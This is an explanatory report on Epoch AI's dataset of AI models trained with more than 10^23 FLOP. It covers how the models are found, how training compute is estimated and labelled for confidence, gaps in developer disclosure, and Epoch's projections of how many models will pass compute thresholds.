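# Epoch AI's tracking of large-scale models trained above 10^23 FLOP

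## What the dataset counts and how its models are found

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that collects data on how developers build artificial intelligence. In April 2024 its researchers published *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), which identified 81 models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations. They called these "large-scale models" and committed to keeping the list up to date. The threshold has not changed since, though only two systems had used that much computation by the end of 2017 and it is now common.

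### The unit and the line

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer's computers feed it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. The model predicts each next token, and the computers adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total is the model's training compute. Training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

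Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), the web page that once housed the dataset, describes the 10^23 FLOP threshold as roughly the compute scale of GPT-3. That model, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about three times the threshold, a small difference on a scale that now spans several powers of ten.

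A single Nvidia A100 chip would need about 25 years to perform 10^23 FLOP, and a thousand chips would need nine days. These figures assume that each chip achieves 40 percent of its peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP per second, as in the calculation for Meta's Llama 2 in *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields of its database. Rahman and colleagues put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, based on cloud rental prices for chips in December 2023.

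Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about 200 times the 10^23 threshold. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 times the threshold.

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to calculating training compute, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, to match how chipmakers state speeds. It counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, although low-precision ones take fewer resources. If a developer builds a new model around one that is already trained, the total includes the older model's training compute.

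Rahman and colleagues gave two reasons for tracking compute. Epoch's earlier research had linked growth in training compute to more capable models, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union had just begun to base reporting requirements on the amount of compute used.

### Searching for models

Developers do not report to any central register of models by training compute, so Epoch AI's researchers had to search for large models themselves. They began with leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a standard test, or benchmark. They reasoned that developers routinely test their models on benchmarks and that the models trained with the most compute tend to score highest.

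The main source of leaderboards was Papers With Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and collected their results. Rahman and colleagues examined the best-performing model on every benchmark for which the site listed more than 100 evaluations. They also estimated the compute of every model on the site with at least 1 billion parameters, using the accompanying paper. They took a second leaderboard, which scores language models on many measures, and a table of models and the products derived from them from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

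The researchers next turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of downloadable models, and automatically filtered for those with more than 100 downloads and at least 1 billion parameters. They added likely candidates from Chatbot Arena, where users put the same question to two models and vote for the better answer.

The parameter filter probably missed very few qualifying models in 2024. By the rule of six, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, more than eight times the 2 trillion Meta used for Llama 2. The filter is likely to miss more as developers train small models on more and more text. The download filter would miss a large model that attracted no users.

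Leaderboards and repositories favour models that people discuss in English. To correct for this, the researchers also searched the web in 15 other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Korean and Persian. They chose three to six keywords in each language and read the top 100 results from 2020 onwards for each keyword, or between 4,500 and 9,000 results in total. They used the search engine most popular among each language's speakers: Baidu for Chinese, Yandex for Russian, Naver for Korean, and Google for the other twelve.

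Searching in Chinese was one of the most productive methods and turned up many models the researchers had not known about. They used Google Translate to translate terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" into Chinese, searched for them on Baidu, and noted every AI model in the first 100 results. They then checked whether each one had plausibly been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. They used two leaderboards for Chinese-language tests, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, as a further check.

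Epoch AI's researchers also read the announcements of leading American and British laboratories, though not exhaustively, and searched the scholarly literature. This search found no large-scale model that the other methods had missed, which is mildly reassuring about the dataset's coverage of models with a published paper but is no evidence about its coverage of models without one.

One of these sources, Papers With Code, which had joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, shut down in July 2025. Its data remain publicly available, according to the online course company Coursera. But *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes part of the information as unrecoverable, including old benchmark tables and many links that outsiders had contributed.

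Hugging Face announced that it would carry on the work of Papers With Code. But López-Moreno and colleagues point out that its leaderboards accept only models publicly available on its platform, whereas Papers With Code took results from anywhere. A search for large models on these leaderboards would therefore miss proprietary ones. In May 2026 a member of Hugging Face's open-source team revived the Papers With Code name. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 test results a week after the launch and invited submissions from outside the usual paper archives, including blog posts. The new site may eventually fill the gap, but it started with models that Hugging Face's software already supports.

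Epoch AI still lists Papers With Code among the sources of its database. It used the site in the past, but its current methods no longer depend on it. When it later searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it relied on recent releases from the leading laboratories, other leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. To find new models in general, it runs an automated Google search every week, and its staff add models they notice themselves.

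### Models without an estimate, and models out of reach

Many developers publish too little about their models for anyone to estimate the training compute. In April 2024 this was true of Claude 3, Anthropic's leading model at the time, and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Rahman and colleagues listed such systems in a separate table of 86 "unconfirmed" models, which may have passed 10^23 FLOP but have no estimate, because leaving them out would have been misleading.

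To compile it, they took the models in Epoch's database that dated from 2022 or later and had no compute figure. They removed models with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion pieces of training data, and models that a developer had made by fine-tuning (further training a finished model). They then checked the rest by hand and removed those that seemed too small, judging by the hardware or by what the model could do.

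Manual judgement matters more than the numerical cut-offs, because a language model that only just met both minimums would have used about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/500 of the 10^23 threshold. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 86 models may fall below that threshold.

The unconfirmed models also differ somewhat from the confirmed ones in that more of them generate images or video or control robots. Companies that sell video generators, such as Runway, rarely disclose their data and hardware, and robotics teams usually have to gather their own data, which they do not publish. Adding the unconfirmed models also moves Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers. The confirmed list therefore underrepresents the more secretive companies.

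Some models are missing from both lists. A laboratory may train a large model and never announce it, and Rahman and colleagues do not know how many have done so. Large models may also go undetected in commercial products. The makers of the security products Darktrace and McAfee, for example, do not disclose technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether those products use a large model.

In other cases, it was unclear whose model a product contained. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT might have run on an OpenAI model or on one that Salesforce had adapted. ByteDance's Tako, a chatbot inside TikTok, was almost certainly not GPT-4, but nobody outside the company knew how much compute had been used to train it. The writing services YouChat and rytr, by contrast, were known to pass their users' requests to OpenAI's GPT models, so listing them would have counted the same models twice.

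These gaps all make the confirmed count too low. As of April 2024, Epoch knew of between 81 and 167 large-scale models, depending on how many of the unconfirmed ones had exceeded 10^23 FLOP. That range excludes an unknown number of secret models.

### The 81 models of April 2024

Of the 81 confirmed models, 69 were language models and another five handled both language and images. The other seven used no text and worked on sound, images or games. The first two models to exceed 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which play the board game Go. DeepMind published both in 2017 and trained them with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. No later game-playing model is on the list.

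Organisations in the United States developed 43 of the models, those in China 19 and those in the United Kingdom six. Another ten came from eight other countries, including two each from France and the United Arab Emirates. The remaining three came from international collaborations. All six British models came from DeepMind. After DeepMind merged with Google's American AI team in April 2023, Epoch classed the combined laboratory's new models as multinational, so a flat British count after that date does not mean that work in London had stopped.

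Of the 81 models, 71 had been produced by companies alone and only two by universities alone. Only 17 had been peer-reviewed by a journal or conference, so most of the technical detail behind the dataset comes from the developers' own accounts.

Anyone could download the weights (the trained parameters) of 38 of the models. The first of these was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Twelve came from China. Most were near the bottom of the range, with 86 percent trained using between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates, used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

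Rahman and colleagues give conflicting counts for 2020. In the summary, they write that only 11 models exceeded 10^23 FLOP that year, but in the body they write that developers trained only two at that scale. The models they name support the smaller number. After the two AlphaGo systems of 2017, they describe Google's chatbot Meena, published in 2020, as the next model at a similar scale, and GPT-3 followed later that year. That makes two new models in 2020 and four in total.

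Epoch's October 2024 page lists five models by 2020, presumably because the researchers had found one more in the meantime. Eleven matches neither the yearly figure nor the running total, but it may be the running total for the end of 2021. The October page lists 32 models by 2022, and the April report lists 21 releases during 2022, which leaves 11 from earlier years. This is a guess, and it mixes two versions of the data. Either way, anyone who quotes the growth from 2020 should start from two new models or from a total of four or five. Growth after 2020 was steep by any of these figures, with 42 releases in 2023 alone.

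### Growth since 2024 and the present database

On 19 June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI opened a data hub on its website with two separate datasets. One held over 800 notable models, chosen for their importance, and the other held over 180 large-scale models. The second figure makes sense as an update of April's combined total of 167, which included the 81 models on the April list and those in the unconfirmed table. It almost certainly does not mean that the number of large-scale models doubled in eleven weeks.

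The later figures have the same ambiguity. In October 2024 Epoch reported 127 models known to exceed the threshold and 94 unconfirmed ones, 221 in total, but elsewhere on the same page it described all 221 as having known compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) mentions at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP.

The newest figure comes from *Records* as of 27 November 2026, where Epoch AI marks 521 models as "possibly over" 10^23 FLOP. This flag covers every model that passed the threshold or may have passed it, and Epoch does not state there how many of the 521 are confirmed. The table separates the two ways of counting. Its placement of the June 2024 and May 2025 figures is inferred from their size and wording.

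| Date | Confirmed models only | Confirmed and possible models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 167 |
| June 2024 | not stated | over 180 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 221 |
| May 2025 | not stated | at least 324 |
| November 2026 | not stated | 521 |

On the broader count, the list has roughly tripled in two years and eight months. It grew by about 14 models a month between October 2024 and May 2025 and by about 11 a month after that. The slower growth is not strong evidence that developers have slowed down, because the count also depends on how hard people look for models. A model just above 10^23 FLOP was news in 2020 but attracts little attention now, and Epoch warns that models far below the largest are less likely to be publicly documented.

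The count also depends on what Epoch treats as one model. When a developer releases a family of models in several sizes, Epoch's inclusion criteria (*Inclusion*) give preference to the version with the most compute. The others get an entry only if they are notable in their own right. The number of large models that a user could download or pay for is therefore higher than the number of entries.

Epoch no longer keeps a separate dataset of large-scale models. It now has a single database of AI models, with 3,731 entries in November 2026, and "large-scale" is one of several labels within it. It is the only label based on a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the overview of the documentation, lists two others, frontier and notable. A frontier model ranked among the largest by training compute when it was released (the top five on the current data page, the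 top ten in the overview), so the compute needed to qualify rises every year. A notable model must meet at least one test of importance, such as state-of-the-art results, more than a million monthly users, or a high training cost. Enough citations also qualify a model, but the threshold is 1,000 on the data page and 5,000 in the criteria.

Staff add entries almost daily. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that a new entry may lack a compute estimate until someone adds one later, so the count of confirmed models for a recent month can rise long after the month ends. Epoch aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and image models since 2018 and probably worse for specialised fields such as audio.

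Other organisations republish the data, sometimes with different rules. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), a chart with data dated 13 May 2026, still cites the April 2024 report as its source. Rahman and colleagues put cross-border projects in a separate category, but Our World in Data credits such a model to every country where one of its authors' institutions is based, so its national figures can add up to more than the number of models.

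In May 2025, Epoch considered only 156 of at least 324 likely large-scale models "notable". The rest had used roughly as much compute as GPT-3 but had not set a record, attracted a million users or otherwise stood out.

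## How training compute is estimated when developers do not disclose it

Epoch AI has a training compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in its database. The best source is the developer. For example, Epoch AI uses Inflection AI's announced figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2. When a developer gives no total, Epoch AI's researchers prefer to count the operations, using the size of the model and of its training data. If they lack those details, they estimate compute from the chips used and the training time. Failing that, they infer it from the model's test scores.

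### Counting operations

The count assumes six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of these come from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Each parameter is the strength of one connection in the network, and using a connection takes one multiplication and one addition.

The other four come from the backward pass, which produces the correction. It takes about twice as much arithmetic, because for each connection the computer must calculate how the error depends on the parameter and also how it depends on the signal arriving from the previous layer. If the model sees its data more than once, the total rises in proportion:

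training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × number of times the model sees the data

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, each used once. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI lists.

For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI applies the formula using only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process each token. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token takes about a tenth of the compute of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. If a developer publishes only the total number of parameters, outsiders cannot apply the formula.

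The researchers can also add up the operations layer by layer. Their worked example is the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. They count 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass, triple it to include the backward pass, and multiply by 7.5 billion tokens, which gives about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shorter formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is more than a third higher even though the model is well documented.

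### Working from chips and time

If the researchers know what hardware a developer used and for how long, they can calculate:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent.

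Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image generator that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 16-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and that utilization was 30 percent. The result is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

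At 50 percent utilization the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP, so the assumed utilization changes the result by less than a factor of two. Other undisclosed details can matter more. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical model for a week on one V100, but did not give the number format or say whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Those omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

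For Llama 2 70B, Meta published enough for Epoch AI to use both methods. Training took about 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours, which comes to 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilization of 40 percent. Counting the operations needed to train 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 9 percent more.

Few developers publish all the details used to estimate training compute. Epoch's database has a parameter count for 64 percent of its models, the number of chips for 23 percent and the training time for 15 percent. It has a utilization figure of the kind Epoch prefers for only 63 models, or 2 percent. Hardware estimates therefore nearly always involve a guess about utilization, so Epoch's researchers prefer to count operations.

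When hardware details are missing, training compute can sometimes be estimated from the cost of training. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a language model developed in France, was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its known training cost and the rates Scaleway charges to rent out chips.

### Inferring compute from test scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, a method called benchmark imputation. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

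The researchers collect the scores of models whose compute they know on many benchmarks, such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. For each benchmark they fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens near the maximum score. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

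Here x is the logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. To estimate an unknown model's compute, the researchers read the curve in reverse:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each benchmark gives one estimate of training compute, and the final estimate is the median. The method works best for scores in the middle of the curve. A one-point change in score moves the curve's input, x, about five times as far at 95 percent as at 50 percent, so a benchmark with a near-perfect score gives a less reliable estimate of compute.

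Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overestimate the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias in its estimates for the leading models of 2024 by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It gave no imputed figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, because it expected the result to be too high.

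Epoch AI also does not impute the compute of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written by people at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, compares o1 at its high setting with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it on. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, although the extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's original compute. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Imputation would attribute the entire gain to a much larger training run.

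The researchers derived the imputed figures by assuming a relationship between test scores and compute, so including them in a study of that relationship would make it look stronger than it is. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these figures out.

To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data, imputed their compute from the remaining models and compared the estimates with the known values. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The last three rows of the table come from a trial in which the researchers removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

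| Model removed | Actual compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
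| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Errors of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but its imputed figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is above it. The same happened with the middle-sized Llama 3 model.

Five of the seven estimates are too high. The test also covers only models whose compute outsiders already know, while the researchers need the method for models from more secretive companies. They think models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were probably more efficient than Llama 3. The error for those models may therefore be larger than 2.2, and the estimates are more likely to be too high.

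Leading video generators have no standard benchmarks, so the researchers made a rougher comparison. Meta's Movie Gen was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2, and both companies had plenty of chips, so the researchers concluded that both models probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but did not estimate a figure for either.

### Confidence labels

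Epoch AI labels its records by how far off the numbers may be. Since June 2024, it has defined the labels as 90 percent intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside the stated range. The table applies each label to an estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about the compute used to train GPT-3.

| Label | Possible error, up or down | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 |
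| Likely | 10 times | 3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 |
| Speculative | 31 times | about 10^22 to 9 × 10^24 |

The Speculative range spans nearly a factor of a thousand. A model labeled Speculative and estimated at 3 × 10^23 FLOP qualifies as large-scale, though it may have used only a tenth of the required 10^23 FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 70 percent chance that the model passed the threshold.

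Epoch AI labels a compute figure Confident if it comes from the developer. A hardware estimate also gets this label if only the utilization is a guess, because the usual range of 30 to 50 percent is narrow. Epoch AI labels its estimate for MedBERT Likely because details are missing. *AI Models*, the public page for the database, attributes Speculative figures to leaks, test scores and partial hardware details, or to developers who mention only "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. The label describes the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure is sometimes more certain than its label suggests.

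Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of training as 90 to 100 days. To reach the estimated total in 95 days, OpenAI would have needed about 20,000 A100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed.

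Taken literally, the label allows anything from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper end exceeds the estimate for Grok 4, which was released more than two years later. That range is surely too wide. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI grades the same estimate "low-precision" and reserves "speculative" for weaker ones.

Other estimates depend on the one for GPT-4. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The researchers raised this to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2, a weaker model, had used that much. Their adjustment is reasonable, but it moves the model from below the European threshold to right on it.

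The evidence for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is weaker still, so the estimate relies on comparisons with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, judging by its test scores and a remark from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models, so it almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore infer a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and list the model at 1.5 × 10^26. This range is much narrower than the database's Speculative label allows, which is hard to justify when each step is inferred from the one before.

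### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

These methods work best for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI adds the compute from both stages, counting an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pre-training.

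Until late 2024, post-training added little to the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models had used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning models changed this. *Three issues* estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training. It also estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and suggests that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total.

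Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model generates many attempts at each task, and outsiders rarely know how many. Chips also run less efficiently when a model generates text. In a comparison of research and training compute, Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. The same number of chip-hours can therefore represent very different amounts of compute, depending on how the developer divided them between the two stages.

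The definition of training compute can change how models compare. In September 2025, Epoch AI's researchers concluded that GPT-5's final training run had very likely used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. They thought GPT-5 had probably used more compute if experiments were included.

The same article implies a higher figure for GPT-4.5 than the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the list of models above 10^25. It estimates that GPT-4.5's pre-training cost around $200 million and Grok 4's training around $500 million. If both companies got the same amount of compute per dollar, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the listed figure. The comparison is crude, but it suggests how uncertain the estimates for leading models are.

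Epoch AI's training compute estimates leave out supporting work such as generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, this work took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises a related question about what to count. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models this way, with the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher. Researchers could add some or all of the teacher's compute to the small model's total, but they would first have to agree on what "training compute" means.

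### The disclosure gap in December 2026

In April 2024 Rahman and colleagues urged developers to report their compute. Our World in Data repeated the request on 7 December 2026 in an article for the general public, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026). The article explains that most of the points on its chart of notable models are indirect estimates by Epoch, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Only Speculative records have errors that large, and most Confident ones should be within a factor of three.

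Models with no compute estimate are a bigger problem than those with uncertain estimates. Ritchie (2026), summarizing a co-written article in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half the models are missing from the chart because researchers cannot estimate their training compute. Most of the missing models are leading ones. On a separate timeline of leading models, none has a compute figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

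Without disclosed compute figures, it is hard to tell why AI is improving. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, shortages of chips and electricity could slow it, whereas better methods do not face the same limits. Ritchie argues that companies could publish their figures immediately, since they already have to track compute for regulators. The figures would be easier to compare if companies also stated whether they included reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the training of any teacher model.

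Companies have disclosed little so far. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, but this does not give an estimate for any one model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure from October of nearly 10^27 operations but does not say who estimated it. That would be about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

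Epoch has also begun to estimate how much computing capacity each leading company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, including OpenAI, and counts the chips they use for research, training and running finished models. These totals put an upper bound on the size of any training run a company could have carried out, but they cannot show how much compute went into a particular model.

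## Forecasting how many models will pass a given level of compute

Many estimates of individual models' training compute are uncertain, but training compute has grown steadily enough for researchers to extrapolate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A US executive order had set a reporting requirement at that level.

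In October 2024 Epoch AI still knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP and changed the expected date for the first one to "2024 or 2025". The first model it placed above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, which Epoch AI lists at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The original forecast was about two months too early, and its compute estimate was too low. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At fourfold annual growth from its announcement that December, the largest model would have taken about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP by February 2025, little more than half of Grok-3's figure. The compute used in the largest training runs grows in jumps, so a forecaster can get the growth rate roughly right and still be wrong about the year a model passes a threshold.

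Rahman and colleagues also expected that by 2026 the largest models would use over 1,000 times as much compute as a 10^24 FLOP model. Grok 4's training run, the largest known to Epoch AI, used about 500 times as much. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra would bring the ratio close to 1,000.

### How fast the largest runs grow

Later estimates of the growth rate are slightly higher. In September 2025 Epoch AI reported that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, fivefold by 3,100 and sixfold by 7,800.

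Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. They would then need to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same rate.

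The supply of chips may not allow that. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run used a constant share of that capacity and lasted 1.4 times as long each year, its compute would grow about 4.6-fold a year, close to the observed rate. Without longer runs, growth would fall to 3.3-fold unless the developer used a larger share of capacity. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories have been increasing their share, but that as it rises, their growth will depend more on total chip production.

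### Epoch AI's projection of May 2025

To forecast the number of models above a threshold, researchers also need to know how many developers will train models close to the size of the largest. In May 2025 Epoch AI published a projection for notable models based on six inputs. Three of them determine the largest training run of each year:

largest run = investment in chips × FLOP/s achieved per dollar × length of the run in seconds

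Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time needs about 29,000 chips. Epoch AI put the cost per chip at $24,000 to $48,000, including servers and networking, or $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion for all 29,000. The largest clusters at the start of 2025 cost about $3 billion, so several companies could already afford a run of 10^26 FLOP.

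The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of compute across models. For the spread, the researchers divided the compute of each model from 2010 to 2024 by that of the largest run at the time. They adjusted the top of the distribution of the resulting fractions to match the expected number of models near the largest run. Then, for each year, they drew one fraction at random for each expected model and counted how many passed the threshold. For example, if the largest run is 10^28 FLOP, every model with a fraction above 1 percent passes 10^26 FLOP.

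The projection counts only models that involve a new training run. DeepSeek's R1 counts together with V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed it.

Epoch AI ran the calculation for three scenarios. In the conservative one, AI progress disappoints investors, and companies finish the clusters under construction but build nothing much larger. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon, and many developers train very large models.

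| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, 10 models pass 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and 80 by 2028. More than 100 pass 10^27 FLOP by 2030.

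The aggressive scenario is close to a physical limit. Its training runs would need about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, whereas Epoch AI expected all AI data centres together to have around 100. An earlier version needed even more, so the researchers cut the cost of its largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. They also cut the cost of the median scenario's largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion.

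The median scenario is more cautious than its description suggests. Epoch AI presents it as a continuation of past trends, in which investment triples and training compute grows 4.6-fold each year. But investment in the scenario rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or only about 2.3-fold a year. With the projected improvements in chips and run length, compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

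The researchers varied one input at a time to see which mattered most. In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many developers train models near the size of the largest. By 2030 this matters little, because the largest runs are far above 10^26 FLOP in every scenario and much smaller models pass it too. The yearly number of notable models and the spread of compute matter throughout. Using the spread from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the counts by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect, and chip efficiency and run length have hardly any.

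In an appendix, Epoch AI reports a back-test that used only older data to predict the number of new models in 2024. With data up to 2022, the predictions were wrong by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models. Errors of this size are small for a threshold that dozens of models pass in a year, but large for one that only a few pass. The researchers extrapolated training compute directly, so they did not test the method's step of deriving compute from investment.

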